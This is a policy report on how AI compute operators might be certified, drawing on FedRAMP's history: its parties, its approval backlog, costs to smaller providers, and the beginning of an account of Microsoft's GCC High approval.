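# Certifying AI compute operators: lessons from government cloud authorization programs

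## What it means to certify a compute operator

A compute operator is a company that runs data centers holding AI chips, for its own use or for customers. Certification is a program's standing finding that such a company, or one of its services, has met stated requirements. AI compute operators have no settled certification of their own, but the US government has approved ordinary cloud services since 2011 through the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), and auditors, reporters and program staff have documented how it has worked. How much of that experience applies to AI compute depends on who the operators are and which risks concern the people who rely on them.

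### Who runs the chips

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The industry calls these companies hyperscalers, and all but Meta rent computing power to outside customers through large cloud businesses.

Specialist GPU clouds, or neoclouds, mainly rent out AI chips. Built In's *AI’s Insatiable Compute Demand Has Sparked a Neocloud Gold Rush* puts their number above 100 worldwide, with about ten gaining serious traction in the United States; many started out mining cryptocurrency. Some own no hardware and resell capacity from hyperscalers or other providers, according to ABI Research, a market research firm.

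Other operators install their own servers in data centers where a landlord leases them space, power and cooling. Equinix, one of the largest of these landlords, wrote in *The Infrastructure Behind AI* (2025) that six leading neoclouds, including CoreWeave and Lambda, had a presence in its data centers.

AI labs don't always own the hardware they use. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of theirs, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026); they rent from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. SpaceX, which bought Elon Musk's lab xAI, does own large data centers, and now rents part of them to Anthropic and Google. Anthropic announced in *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* that it would use all the capacity of one SpaceX site, Colossus 1, so its models run in a competitor's facility. Anthropic may also become an operator itself.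 Its stock market filing includes plans for its own data centers, according to Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026).

A single contract can involve several of these roles. Microsoft gets some of its capacity from neoclouds and rents it to its own customers, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. A lab could therefore sign with a hyperscaler and end up on a neocloud's servers in a landlord's building, and certifying only the hyperscaler would not show who controls physical access to those servers. FedRAMP addresses part of this problem. It certifies a "cloud service offering", meaning one packaged product, rather than the whole company. Since November 2026, its public listing has also shown which outside resources each offering depends on and whether those resources are certified, according to its changelog (FedRAMP, 2026). For AI compute, the right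 unit to certify could be the service, the company or the individual site. The choice matters more than it does for email software because the chips themselves are part of what needs protecting.

### Who would rely on a certificate

A lab that rents compute worries first about its model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI model, because anyone who copies them has the model. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) lists weights, proprietary algorithms and training data among the assets in AI data centers, and expects both nation-state attackers and sophisticated insiders to target them. When the operator trains its own models, as SpaceX and Google do, some of those insiders work for a rival. The lab also worries about tampering. *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that hackers who gain access to a model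 can plant vulnerabilities in it or bias its outputs.

A lab can also lose the capacity itself. After the Colossus 1 deal, Musk wrote that SpaceX reserved the right to take the compute back if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. In *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that Musk would presumably be the judge of that, and called this a new form of supply chain risk. A security audit would not catch this risk because it comes from the contract terms.

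Governments that buy computing services worry about data leaks and outages. Chip exporters worry about what happens after the sale, when a buyer may pass the chips on to someone who could not legally have bought them, or rent them to that person over the internet. Epoch AI excludes smuggled chips from its estimates of Chinese computing power, and notes that Chinese companies can also rent computing capacity abroad. An insurer covering a data center would want some basis for pricing the risk of theft and outages. Lenders probably would too, since AI chips increasingly serve as collateral for the debt used to buy them.

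Existing certificates cover only part of this. FedRAMP (2026) defines a reportable incident as one that affects, or is likely to affect, the confidentiality or integrity of federal customer data, meaning data that federal agencies own. Under this definition, the theft of a lab's weights from a FedRAMP-certified cloud would not count unless agency data was also affected. Nor would an outage alone, a smuggled rack of chips or a customer on a sanctions list. Controls that protect agency data presumably give some protection to everything else on the same machines, but FedRAMP does not aim to certify that. A certification program need not be limited to security, though. The Carnegie Endowment's *Cloud Certification and Auditing* observes that certification can also raise customers' confidence in other qualities of a cloud service.

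### FedRAMP's purpose and parties

In December 2010 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies' spending and management, began requiring agencies to move computing to the cloud where feasible. Each agency vetted cloud services for itself, and ProPublica reported that agencies sometimes interpreted the same federal security requirements differently. Steven VanRoekel, then the federal government's chief information officer, set up FedRAMP by memo on 8 December 2011. Its principle was "do once, use many times", meaning that one thorough security review produces a package of evidence that every other agency can reuse. Congress wrote the program into law in December 2022 with the FedRAMP Authorization Act. In July 2024 OMB (2024) cancelled VanRoekel's memo and replaced it with new rules. FedRAMP describes this change as creating a new program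 under the old name.

The program office sits in the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing. It writes the rules, reviews packages and keeps the Marketplace, the public list of approved services. The office is small, with roughly two dozen employees and a budget of $10 million a year, according to ProPublica. Agencies are the customers, and an agency that wants a service may sponsor its provider through approval. The provider has to meet the requirements and usually hires an assessor, an accredited private firm, to test whether it does. A board of officials from the Defense Department, Homeland Security and the General Services Administration sets the requirements. Its predecessor, the Joint Authorization Board, also decided whether to approve individual services, and that route to approval was still open in 2023, after the act had provided for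 the new board. *Cloud Security* (2024), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programs for Congress, describes how these parties work together.

### The five parts of a scheme

Any scheme for certifying compute operators needs a standard, an assessor, a decision-maker, monitoring after approval and a sanction. VanRoekel's 2011 *Original FedRAMP Memorandum*, which laid out the program, included all five.

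The standard is a list of controls, which are required security measures such as encrypting data in transit. A baseline is the set of controls required at a given level. VanRoekel had the government's chief information officers draw FedRAMP's baseline from NIST SP 800-53, the US government's general catalog of security controls. The level depended on how much harm a failure could do. A scheme for AI data centers could borrow much of this, but it would need additional controls for the attackers and equipment specific to those data centers.

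The assessor checks whether the provider does what the standard requires. Under FedRAMP, the provider hires and pays its own assessor. This means the government doesn't pay for the assessment, and the number of assessors can grow with demand. It also gives the assessor a commercial reason to keep its client happy.

That is one reason for a separate decision-maker, who reads the assessor's evidence and can refuse approval. In the 2011 design, the Joint Authorization Board made this decision for the services it chose to review, and agencies made it for the rest. Under the 2024 rules, the FedRAMP director decides what the program approves, and each agency decides what risk it will accept for itself. A decision-maker with too few staff to read the evidence is, in effect, relying on the assessor's opinion.

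Approval reflects a system's state on a particular day, but cloud systems change constantly. FedRAMP defines "drift" as changes that take a system away from its intended and assessed state. Providers must therefore keep checking, reporting on and fixing their systems after approval, a process called continuous monitoring. They also typically undergo an independent assessment each year.

Finally, someone must be able to revoke the approval. VanRoekel gave the board that power in 2011. On 7 July 2026 FedRAMP emailed the security contact of every certified service to see who would answer. FedRAMP (2026) reported that 652 services responded and 10 did not, even after further messages, and it began the process of revoking those 10 certificates. FedRAMP also warned in *Updating to 2026 Rules* that providers who don't adjust to the current rules will lose certification. Those are real penalties,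 but the email test only catches providers that don't respond. Revoking the certificate of a large provider that responds promptly, and that much of the government depends on, would be much harder.

### Certification, authorization, licensing and self-declaration

People use these words loosely, and FedRAMP's own history shows the damage that can do.

An authorization is an agency official's decision to accept the risk of using a service. For example, Melinda Rogers, then deputy chief information officer at the US Justice Department, authorized a Microsoft cloud suite for the department in early 2020. Her decision bound nobody else. A certification, such as "FedRAMP Certified," is the program's finding, which others can build on. OMB's *M-24-15 Section IV. The FedRAMP Authorization Process* calls FedRAMP's approval a presumption rather than an endorsement. An agency must treat the existing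 security assessment as adequate at the same or a lower level unless it can demonstrate a need for more or finds the package wholly or substantially deficient. An official at that agency must still sign the authorization.

A license is legal permission to do something that would otherwise be unlawful. Exporters need one from the US Commerce Department to ship the most advanced AI chips to certain countries. The department can also approve a foreign buyer in advance as a validated end user, so that each shipment no longer needs its own license. Self-declaration is the other extreme, in which the provider vouches for itself. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, keeps a public registry called STAR. At its entry level, providers publish a completed questionnaire about their own controls, and no outsider tests the answers. This is quick and cheap, and customers can see what the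 provider is willing to claim in public.

Until 2026, FedRAMP used "authorization" for both its own approvals and agencies' decisions. As a result, according to a proposal FedRAMP published that January, providers often took its approval to mean that any agency could start using their service at once, and federal employees made the same mistake. The proposal also said that some agency security officials adopted services without opening the package because they believed FedRAMP or another agency was monitoring the service for them. It would have introduced two labels, "Certified" for the traditional document-based path and "Validated" for a newer one that relies on automated evidence, each with six numbered levels.

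On 4 May 2026, FedRAMP renamed "FedRAMP Authorization" to "FedRAMP Certification" and replaced its Low, Moderate and High levels with classes B, C and D. Class A, below them, is a time-limited entry tier. The final rules came out in June. *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, explains that the new word is meant to stop people confusing FedRAMP's decision with an agency's authorization to operate. The statute still uses the old term, so FedRAMP defines a certified service as meeting the legal requirement to be "FedRAMP authorized". Audits and news coverage from before May 2026 use "authorization" for both FedRAMP's decision and the agency's.

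The new word leaves open the harder question of what the certificate promises. Under OMB's 2024 rules, approval means that a service's security has been assessed and is presumed adequate. Under FedRAMP's January proposal, approval meant only that the program had packaged the information an agency needs to make its own decision, and the proposed levels would have measured the depth of that information, not how secure the service was. That may be enough for a federal department with security staff, but it is much less useful to a chip exporter with a shipment waiting or a small lab choosing between GPU clouds. Neither has anyone whose job is to read the package, so both would probably treat the certificate as proof of adequate security.

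Congress asked whether the program was working. In the reporting section of the 2022 act, which FedRAMP reproduces, it required annual figures on the average time to issue an approval. It also told the Government Accountability Office to examine costs, including the burden on small businesses, and whether agencies had processes to monitor cloud services continuously. Programs like this can be compared on four measures, which are time, cost, the value of monitoring, and security incidents at approved providers. The act's reporting list covers the first three but not security incidents.

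## Why FedRAMP approval took years

By the start of fiscal year 2025, on 1 October 2024, FedRAMP had approved just over 350 cloud services in 13 years, according to its review of that year (FedRAMP, 2025). The program office's final review alone took more than a year and at times nearly two. A provider that had managed to find a sponsor could expect the whole process to take two to three years.

These figures are for FedRAMP's traditional path, now called Rev5 after revision 5 of the NIST catalog of controls. The provider describes in writing how it meets each control, and then an assessor, an agency and the program office each check the result.

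### From finding a sponsor to final review

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) described the steps to FedRAMP approval in its January 2024 audit and asked six agencies and 13 providers about the difficulties they had faced. Two providers did not respond, and GAO warned that such a small sample can't represent all agencies and providers.

The provider first needed an agency to sponsor it. It could hire an assessor for a preliminary check and earn the label "FedRAMP Ready", which was meant to reassure hesitant agencies. Even so, four providers told GAO they had trouble finding a sponsor. Agencies wanted to use their services but didn't want to pay for the extra staff or contractors that sponsoring required. Most of the agencies' own estimates fell between $69,000 and $400,000 per service. The sponsor bears that cost and every other agency can reuse the result, so each agency does best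 to wait for another to go first. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, said in 2024 that several agencies sponsored none of the cloud services they used. A neocloud that mainly serves AI labs would have an even harder time, since it may have no agency customer to ask.

Once it had a sponsor, the provider held a kickoff meeting with the agency and the program office and finished its system security plan, which lists the security requirements and describes the controls that meet them. Often the provider had to rebuild the service before it could write the plan truthfully. Eight providers told GAO that these changes were slow and expensive, usually because they had designed their services for commercial customers. Two had to change their encryption to meet a federal standard, and four had to duplicate functions such as vulnerability management in a separate environment for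 government users.

The assessor then wrote a test plan with the agency's input, tested the service and reported its findings. The provider responded with a "plan of action and milestones", which tracks the weaknesses and the work to fix them. Two providers complained that assessors interpreted the requirements inconsistently, which could add a lot to the cost.

Next, the agency reviewed the package, sent questions back and analyzed the remaining risk. If an official accepted that risk, the agency issued an authority to operate. Agencies and providers blamed each other for delays at this stage. The Department of Veterans Affairs said that providers were slow to supply documents. Providers said that agencies had no formal review process, and that when an authorizing official left, the replacement had to learn the case from the start.

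Finally, the program office reviewed the assessor's test plan and report, the provider fixed any remaining problems, and FedRAMP listed the service as approved. The sponsor had already made its decision, so the long wait mostly delayed other agencies that hoped to reuse the work.

### The Joint Authorization Board route

Until 2024, a provider could avoid the search for a sponsor by applying to the Joint Authorization Board, whose members were the chief information officers of the Defense Department, Homeland Security and the General Services Administration (GSA). The provider submitted a business case, and the board chose which services to take on, partly by how many agencies already used them. This route required the preliminary check. After the full assessment, the board examined the package in depth and, if satisfied, issued a provisional authority to operate. This route also had delays.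 One provider told GAO that for several months after it submitted its package, the board didn't answer its requests for an update.

The board's replacement, the FedRAMP Board, launched in May 2024. GSA's *FedRAMP Board Launched to Support Safe, Secure Use* (2024) listed a smooth transition as the new board's initial focus, but the transition wasn't smooth. The old board had paused work on providers it had already accepted, and FedRAMP (2024) acknowledged in August that the pause had nothing to do with those providers. It told them to look for an agency willing to authorize them, and offered a limited number of them direct approval by FedRAMP itself, through a process it had yet to build. FedRAMP also had to find someone to monitor the services the old board had approved, and began transferring that work to that board's three member agencies, to other agencies that used the services, or to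 its own staff.

The House Oversight Committee (2024) complained in September that there appeared to be "no transition strategy". FedRAMP later wrote that the board had shut down unexpectedly for nearly a year. A provider on this route could lose that time through no fault of its own.

### The queue

Nearly 90 services were waiting for approval at the start of fiscal 2025, and FedRAMP planned to complete only 50 that year. At that rate, clearing the queue would take about 1.8 years if no new services joined it. This fits the one to two years that FedRAMP reported for reviews, and suggests that services spent most of that time waiting for a reviewer.

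New packages kept joining the queue. Before fiscal 2025, the most FedRAMP had received in a year was 67, in fiscal 2023, according to its July post (FedRAMP, 2025). With 67 packages arriving and 50 leaving, the queue would grow from 90 to 107 in a year, and a service that joined it then would wait 2.1 years. In the first ten months of fiscal 2025, FedRAMP received 69 packages, or about 83 a year. At that rate, the queue would reach 123 and the wait would be about two and a half years.

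FedRAMP reported a backlog of more than 75 services in mid-2024, nearly 90 that October and more than 100 around January 2025, which is consistent with this kind of growth. These numbers come from separate posts, though, and FedRAMP may not have counted the same way each time.

The plan for 50 approvals wasn't unusually low, since FedRAMP had averaged fewer than 50 a year over the previous five years. Anyone setting up a certification for compute operators could estimate in advance whether more operators will apply each year than reviewers can handle. If so, the wait will keep growing, however good the standard is.

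### How FedRAMP cleared the backlog

By December 2024 FedRAMP had made clearing the backlog its top priority, moving nearly all its staff to reviews and setting most other work aside. With the new board's approval, it also changed the aim of the final review. Reviewers now checked that agencies had the information they needed to make their own risk decisions, "instead of FedRAMP trying to eliminate all risk", as FedRAMP put it.

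By the end of July 2025, FedRAMP had approved more than 100 services in six months, the queue had fallen below 15, and a typical review took less than five weeks. GSA (2025) announced 114 approvals so far in fiscal 2025, more than double the total for fiscal 2024. By the end of September, FedRAMP had approved 131 services on the Rev5 path, and final review took less than 30 days. It approved another 13 through the pilot of FedRAMP 20x, the newer path that relies on automated evidence, bringing the year's total to 144 (FedRAMP, *Timeline*).

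The published numbers don't add up. If the queue started at 90 packages, gained 69 by July and lost 114 through approval, 45 should have been left, but FedRAMP reported fewer than 15. Some providers may have withdrawn, or FedRAMP may have sent packages back for more work and stopped counting them. Providers whose packages were sent back would still have been waiting, even though the queue no longer included them.

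### Final review time and total time

The 30 days cover only the final review, which starts when FedRAMP receives the package. By then the provider has already found a sponsor, written its security plan, passed the assessor's test and won the agency's authorization. FedRAMP's old estimates were two to three years for the whole process and one to two years for the final review, which leaves roughly a year between finding a sponsor and submitting the package. Clearing the backlog did not shorten that year. A provider that had a sponsor in late 2025 should therefore have expected to spend a year or more, not the 30 days a headline might suggest.

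The search for a sponsor comes on top of that, and these figures leave out providers that never find one. FedRAMP's *RFC-0023 Rev5 Program Certifications (No Sponsor Required)*, a proposal from January 2026, called sponsorship the biggest challenge for providers for many years and said that cuts to agencies' security budgets had made it worse. It proposed a temporary Rev5 route without a sponsor, and FedRAMP thought it could complete 40 to 50 approvals that way that year. The route would exclude services at the highest level, because FedRAMP's staff could review three to five lower-level services with the same effort. To keep poor packages out of the queue, FedRAMP wanted to accept only assessors with recent successful approvals. A provider whose package lacked information on 11 or more requirements would have to wait three months before trying again.

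According to FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026), the temporary route opened on 10 August 2026 to eligible Class B and C providers that had held the FedRAMP Ready label or lost their sponsor. FedRAMP will stop taking new Rev5 applications in June 2027.

Even after approval, providers needed a separate sign-off for each major change to a service, which took 4 to 12 months according to a 2023 complaint by the Business Software Alliance, a trade group. A similar rule for AI data centers could delay an operator every time it installed a new generation of chips.

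### Budget and staff

FedRAMP cleared the backlog while its budget and workforce were shrinking. The figures below come from the public roadmap FedRAMP kept for its own planning, as of October 2025.

| Fiscal year | Budget | Total staff, including contractors |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About $24 million | No figure given |
| 2025 | About $22 million, cut to about $11 million in the second quarter | 80 in January, 20 in July, 28 at year end |
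| 2026 | About $10 million | Target of 43 |

About $6 million of the 2024 budget was temporary money from the American Rescue Plan, the 2021 pandemic relief law. After the cut in 2025, FedRAMP canceled nearly all spending that didn't pay for staff. Most of the people who left were contractors. The trade news site MeriTalk reported in *Program Shrinking to Core Feds, Monitoring Meetings Canceled* that the program had about 18 federal employees and about 80 contractors in late 2024, somewhat more than FedRAMP's own peak figure of 80 for both groups together. At the end of fiscal 2025, nine of the 28 remaining people worked mainly on Rev5.

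In its roadmap for 2024 and 2025, FedRAMP planned to get faster with a "larger, more technical" staff and a lighter review only for pilot partners with mature processes. Instead, it ended up with a much smaller staff and changed the review for everyone. FedRAMP's director, Pete Waterman, said in Nextgov/FCW's *GSA launches second phase of FedRAMP 20x backed by OMB* (2025) that hiring would probably be one of its biggest problems in the following months.

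### Efficiency or shallower review

Approvals more than doubled in a year when total staff fell by as much as three quarters. This was partly because nearly all the remaining staff worked on reviews, while many of those who left may have done other work. Even so, each review probably involved less work than before.

The argument for efficiency is that a package is no safer after sitting unread for a year, so ending the wait did not reduce security. The sponsor and the assessor had also already examined each package. *RAMPcon 2025*, a commentary by Coalfire, which assesses providers for FedRAMP, credits Waterman with fixing one of the most costly barriers to entry. It reports that the program office's comments were usually about documentation, not how providers had implemented their controls. Coalfire has an interest in this view because its clients want fast approvals, but it also saw those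 comments first-hand. If Coalfire is right, FedRAMP lost little by making fewer of these comments.

However, the change of aim reduced what FedRAMP checked, by its own description, and left agencies with more of the responsibility. In March 2025 FedRAMP told agencies that it expected them to review Rev5 packages in depth and make their own risk assessments. Many were badly placed to do so. Officials at five of the six agencies in GAO's audit had said that they lacked the money, staff or time to sponsor a service properly. Sources quoted in MeriTalk's *GSA's FedRAMP Revamp* worried that a smaller FedRAMP would push work onto agencies that were under pressure to cut staff. FedRAMP later acknowledged that some agency officials didn't even open the package. Commenting on the wider overhaul in Nextgov/FCW's *GSA launches FedRAMP revamp* (2025), Representative Gerry Connolly, who wrote the FedRAMP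 Authorization Act, asked for "clear assurance" of rigorous security outcomes. One service that FedRAMP approved while clearing the backlog, Microsoft's GCC High, never had a full review.

FedRAMP's budget shows how much it relied on other people's reviews. Waterman told MeriTalk in 2026 that FedRAMP had done "a couple" of Rev5 certifications itself, without a sponsoring agency, for a total of $1 million. If that means two, each cost about $500,000. In fiscal 2025, FedRAMP had an $11 million budget for 131 approvals, or at most $84,000 for each. At that price, the final review must have been a check on the sponsor's work rather than a second full review, so its value depended on how carefully the sponsor had done that work.

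Waterman wants FedRAMP to take over both initial and ongoing certification from agencies. At $500,000 each, 100 certifications a year would cost $50 million, five times the program's budget, so the plan depends on FedRAMP 20x making reviews far cheaper.

This evidence suggests that approvals became faster mainly because services spent less time in the queue, and partly because the review was shallower. Whether the shallower review let weak services through is harder to judge, because FedRAMP's published results for 2025 count approvals and days, which don't measure security. Independent assessors could test this directly by re-examining a sample of services approved before and after the change in December 2024 and comparing what they found.

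## What approval costs smaller providers

Providers spend most of the cost of FedRAMP approval on rebuilding the service, writing documents and paying an assessor, all before the package reaches the program office. Clearing the office's backlog in 2025 therefore did little to reduce the cost. The total is uncertain because no one collects the figures systematically. Published estimates range from about $300,000 to more than $4 million, and some of the low ones leave out large expenses.

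### What GAO's questionnaires found

GAO's January 2024 audit is the most careful attempt to measure the cost of approval. Three of the 13 providers GAO questioned were small businesses. The estimates GAO collected ranged from tens of thousands to millions of dollars, and the smallest came from agencies, which pay only for their own part of the work.

Eight of the providers, including all three small businesses, gave GAO cost figures for approvals they pursued between 2020 and 2022. The costs ranged from $300,000 to $3.7 million and averaged about $1.55 million. Three other providers had no cost data.

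The eight providers' estimates covered different costs. All of them included the assessor's fee, but four left out labor and contractors, and only three, two of them from small businesses, included infrastructure upgrades. One provider's estimate of $367,000 covered only the assessor. One small business reported $3 million for labor, contractors, the assessor and infrastructure. This doesn't mean that small firms pay more, since that firm may have counted more of its costs. GAO did not publish separate totals for the other two small businesses.

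GAO did not verify the cost figures. It also chose providers whose services had recently won approval or were already popular with agencies, so its sample excluded companies that ran out of money partway through the process. Those companies matter most in judging whether cost keeps small firms out.

The agencies' estimates for sponsoring a service ranged from $12,000 to $706,000. Veterans Affairs estimated an average of about $380,000 across 27 services, and the Small Business Administration $18,000 across two. Some of this gap comes from different methods. Homeland Security included annual assessments after approval, and the Labor Department tracked no costs. David Hinchman, the GAO director responsible for the audit, told a 2024 workshop covered by MeriTalk that having no estimate to show a chief financial officer can be a "huge" roadblock to funding. OMB's July 2024 rules then required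 agencies, but not providers, to report their costs, and GAO closed its recommendation.

### Industry estimates

In 2016 Matt Goodrich, then FedRAMP's director, published an average authorization cost of $2.25 million, based on four providers that had gone through the Joint Authorization Board. Three sold infrastructure and one sold software. Federal Times' *Average FedRAMP authorization costs $2.25M* breaks this down into $1.1 million for engineering, $500,000 for the assessor, $400,000 for documentation, and $250,000 for reviews and the updates that followed. One of the four had spent $500,000 and another about $4 million. Nextgov's *Cloud approval can cost over $2 million* (2016) reports that companies that retrofitted a commercial system paid more than those that had built with federal requirements in mind.

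Goodrich's breakdown helps explain why GAO's cost estimates vary so widely. Assessor fees made up about 22% of the total, so a provider that paid its assessor $367,000 might have spent about $1.65 million in all. This is a rough extrapolation from four companies, but it suggests that many of the low estimates cover only part of the cost.

Coalfire, the assessor, has been linked to two very different estimates of what FedRAMP authorization costs. *FedRAMP Program opens the door to charging CSPs* (Chaiko, 2025) puts the average initial cost at $2 million, covering specialized staff, advice, security tools and the assessment. Chaiko, who advises Coalfire's clients, credits the figure to an independent study but does not name it. An earlier Coalfire analysis of about 500 of its own projects found a range of $350,000 to $865,000, according to Federal News Network's *New report tries to bust FedRAMP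 myths about cost, usage*. The higher figure supported Chaiko's argument against charging providers a fee, an idea FedRAMP had raised in December 2024, while the lower range supported Coalfire's case that FedRAMP was affordable. The lower range may also leave out some of what clients spent on their own engineers, since Coalfire may have known less about those costs than about its own fees.

Secureframe, which sells compliance software, estimates that at the Moderate level the assessor costs $150,000 to $300,000 or more and upkeep costs $75,000 to $200,000 a year. Goodrich's four providers averaged $1 million a year for continuous monitoring alone. They mostly sold infrastructure, which may cost more to monitor, and Secureframe's range depends on how much of the work a provider automates. Together, these estimates make $2 million a reasonable planning figure for a company that has to adapt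 a commercial product, though its upkeep is much harder to predict.

### The cost-reporting rule FedRAMP dropped

The FedRAMP Authorization Act requires the program to regularly review the cost of independent assessments. FedRAMP had no way to do so, because providers sign private contracts with assessors. FedRAMP's *RFC-0019 Reporting Assessment Costs*, proposed on 13 January 2026, would have required providers to report the price, hours and dates of their first and later assessments, and assessors to sign off on the figures. A new applicant that refused would have been turned away for three months, and a certified provider could have lost its certification for at least six months. FedRAMP promised not to share figures that identified a company unless the law required it.

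Thirty commenters submitted 48 comments, and on 18 February FedRAMP abandoned the plan. According to FedRAMP's *Outcome from RFC-0019 Reporting Assessment Costs* (2026), their main objection was that the government should not collect the terms of a private deal. Some said that companies might falsify their numbers. Others argued that assessments differ too much in scope for anyone to compare prices. FedRAMP agreed that the requirement was unreasonable and said it would have to rely on the limited information already public.

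The strongest objection was about scope, but FedRAMP could have dealt with much of it by comparing only services of similar size and level. Even full compliance with the proposal would have revealed only assessors' fees. The proposal did not ask about engineering, which on Goodrich's figures costs more than twice as much.

A week later FedRAMP (2026) also dropped a plan to have cloud providers, assessors and consultants publish their prices. Nearly all industry commenters had raised concerns about the plan, while nearly all agency commenters liked it. Assessors set their own prices and publish no rate cards, according to Knox Systems' *What Does FedRAMP Actually Cost?*. A company seeking approval for the first time therefore has little way to tell whether a quote is fair.

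### A $2 million cost at two companies

The table compares a company with yearly revenue of $20 million and one with $2 billion, assuming that approval costs $2 million and upkeep costs $1 million a year, as they did for Goodrich's providers.

| | $20 million company | $2 billion company |
|---|---|---|
| Approval, as a share of one year's revenue | 10% | 0.1% |
| Upkeep, as a share of each year's revenue | 5% | 0.05% |
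| Approval and five years of upkeep, as a share of five years' revenue | 7% | 0.07% |
| Federal sales needed to break even, as a share of revenue | 35% | 0.35% |

The last row assumes that the company earns 20 cents of profit on each dollar of federal sales before these costs. Approval and five years of upkeep cost $7 million, or $1.4 million a year, so the company needs $7 million a year in federal sales to break even. This is a large risk for the smaller company, which has to commit the money before it knows whether agencies will buy. If upkeep costs $200,000 a year, the top of Secureframe's range, the company needs only $3 million a year in federal sales, or 15% of its revenue.

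Approval costs rise somewhat as companies grow, because a larger service usually gives an assessor more to test. But even if the larger company paid $4 million, that would be only 0.2% of its revenue. After speaking to more than 40 small businesses, FedRAMP (2018) reported that approval took a proportionally larger share of their resources, but that they could move faster because they had fewer layers of management.

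Compute operators vary a lot on this measure. A $2 million approval adds 2% to the investment of an operator that spends $100 million on chips. A neocloud that owns no hardware and resells other companies' capacity is much more like the $20 million company in the table.

### Barriers other than money

Two of the four providers that told GAO they had trouble finding a sponsor were small businesses. In FedRAMP's 2022 survey, assessors and providers called the sponsor requirement a "major pain point". According to another Coalfire commentary, *Did FedRAMP Just Kill the Idea of “Sponsors”?* (Masella, 2026), success often depended less on a provider's technical readiness than on its ability to persuade an agency. That favors companies that already have government customers and a sales team in Washington. Some agencies also required FedRAMP approval before a company could bid, so a newcomer could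 be barred from bidding for the customer it needed to get approved.

Sponsorship lasted partly because it spread the government's costs across many agencies. FedRAMP estimated that each Rev5 approval could cost the government hundreds of thousands of dollars, and that monitoring could add tens of thousands. Agencies may have overestimated the risk they took on as sponsors. FedRAMP now tells them that a sponsor accepts the risk only for its own use of a service. Its newer routes, including FedRAMP 20x, let providers apply without a sponsor.

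Small providers also struggled with having to run a separate government version of a product. All three small businesses in GAO's sample were among the eight that found it slow and costly to adapt their services. A second environment requires a second set of tools and more work from the same engineers. A company that rents out GPUs could also have to set chips aside for government customers and pay for them while they sit idle.

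Experience also helps. Chaiko complained of "unwritten rules" that providers discovered only during review. For example, FedRAMP's guidance on where to draw a system's boundary had been in draft since September 2022, but reviewers were already applying it. A company that has taken ten products through approval knows about such rules, while a newcomer has to pay a consultant or learn them during review.

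### Hosting on an approved platform

The usual workaround is to run the product on infrastructure that FedRAMP has already approved. According to Chaiko, a provider that does this inherits most of the controls for maintenance, storage media and physical security, which shortens the review. Knox Systems sells hosting of this kind. The provider still has to secure its own software and control who can log in, and it depends on its host's prices and FedRAMP approval.

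Inheriting security controls works much better for software than for infrastructure, and agency use fits that pattern. Of the 1,478 uses of FedRAMP approvals that GAO counted at major agencies in April 2023, 955 were for software alone and 54 for infrastructure alone. It is also cheaper and easier for small businesses to offer software than computing power, according to Deltek's *How are Small Businesses Faring in the Federal Cloud Market?* (2026). A neocloud that owns its servers would itself be the infrastructure, so it could inherit little. It might inherit guards and locked doors from a certified landlord, but it would have to secure the machines itself. If it rented from a hyperscaler instead, it could inherit more but would depend on one of its largest competitors.

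### Veterans Affairs lets uncertified companies bid

In July 2026 Zack Schwartz, deputy chief information officer of the Department of Veterans Affairs, told staff in *FedRAMP and Cloud Procurement Clarification* (2026) that their procurement documents must not state or imply that a company needs existing FedRAMP certification to compete for or win a contract. A company can therefore win a contract first, but it must still meet the department's security requirements and obtain its authorization before the service goes into operation. It should expect to supply a security assessment report, system diagrams, an inventory of its equipment and software, and vulnerability scans. FedScoop's *VA won't require existing FedRAMP certification for cloud contracts, memo reveals* (2026) reports that the authorization could take 60 days.

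The change helps a small company mainly by reducing its risk, because the company can win a contract before spending money on security. The security still costs as much as before. The resulting authorization covers only Veterans Affairs, so selling to other agencies may still require FedRAMP certification. The change also creates a risk for the department, because refusing authorization becomes more awkward once it has signed a contract and has staff waiting for the service.

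### Whether cost kept small companies out

Small companies have clearly been able to get authorized. FedRAMP reported in 2018 that more than 30% of its providers were small businesses. Coalfire's *Securealities* found that more than 40% of authorized providers had revenue below $100 million. Deltek's database shows federal cloud spending with small businesses rising from $3.8 billion in fiscal 2023 to $4.4 billion in fiscal 2025, although this spending was flat at civilian agencies in the final year.

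This evidence doesn't show how many small companies would have entered if approval had been cheaper. The two shares are old and use different definitions of small. Deltek counts contract dollars, which can grow even if fewer companies share them. FedRAMP reached 500 approved services in the first half of 2026, according to MeriTalk's *FedRAMP Hits 500 Authorized Cloud Services*, but the growth could come from big companies adding products. Participants in FedRAMP's 2022 survey called cost an obstacle, including for small businesses, and GAO warned that the difficulties could deter them. Neither source counted companies that gave up.

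Cost probably kept some small companies out, especially those that expected only modest federal sales, but nobody has measured how many. In *Require FedRAMP to Track More Granular Metrics* (2020), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, asked Congress to require better data, including how long approval takes for vendors of different sizes. Those data would show whether small applicants wait longer for approval, but finding the companies that looked at the price and never applied would take a survey of cloud providers outside the program.

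## The approval of Microsoft's GCC High without a full review

On 26 December 2024 FedRAMP approved Government Community Cloud High (GCC High), a version of Microsoft's Office 365 meant for sensitive government data. Its reviewers had finished reviewing only two of the product's many services, Exchange Online email and Teams, and had written that they lacked confidence in assessing its overall security. ProPublica reconstructed the case in 2026 from internal memos, emails, meeting minutes and interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors, some of them anonymous. Microsoft acknowledges the long dispute but rejects ProPublica's conclusions.

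### The Justice Department's approval and the missing diagrams

The Justice Department holds court and law enforcement records, and only US citizens may help run its IT systems unless it grants a waiver. Its specialists recommended GCC High because they believed it could meet these needs. Microsoft hired Coalfire to assess the suite and later replaced it with another assessor, Kratos. The department then evaluated the suite itself against FedRAMP's requirements. In early 2020 Melinda Rogers, the department's deputy chief information officer, authorized GCC High and soon deployed it department-wide.

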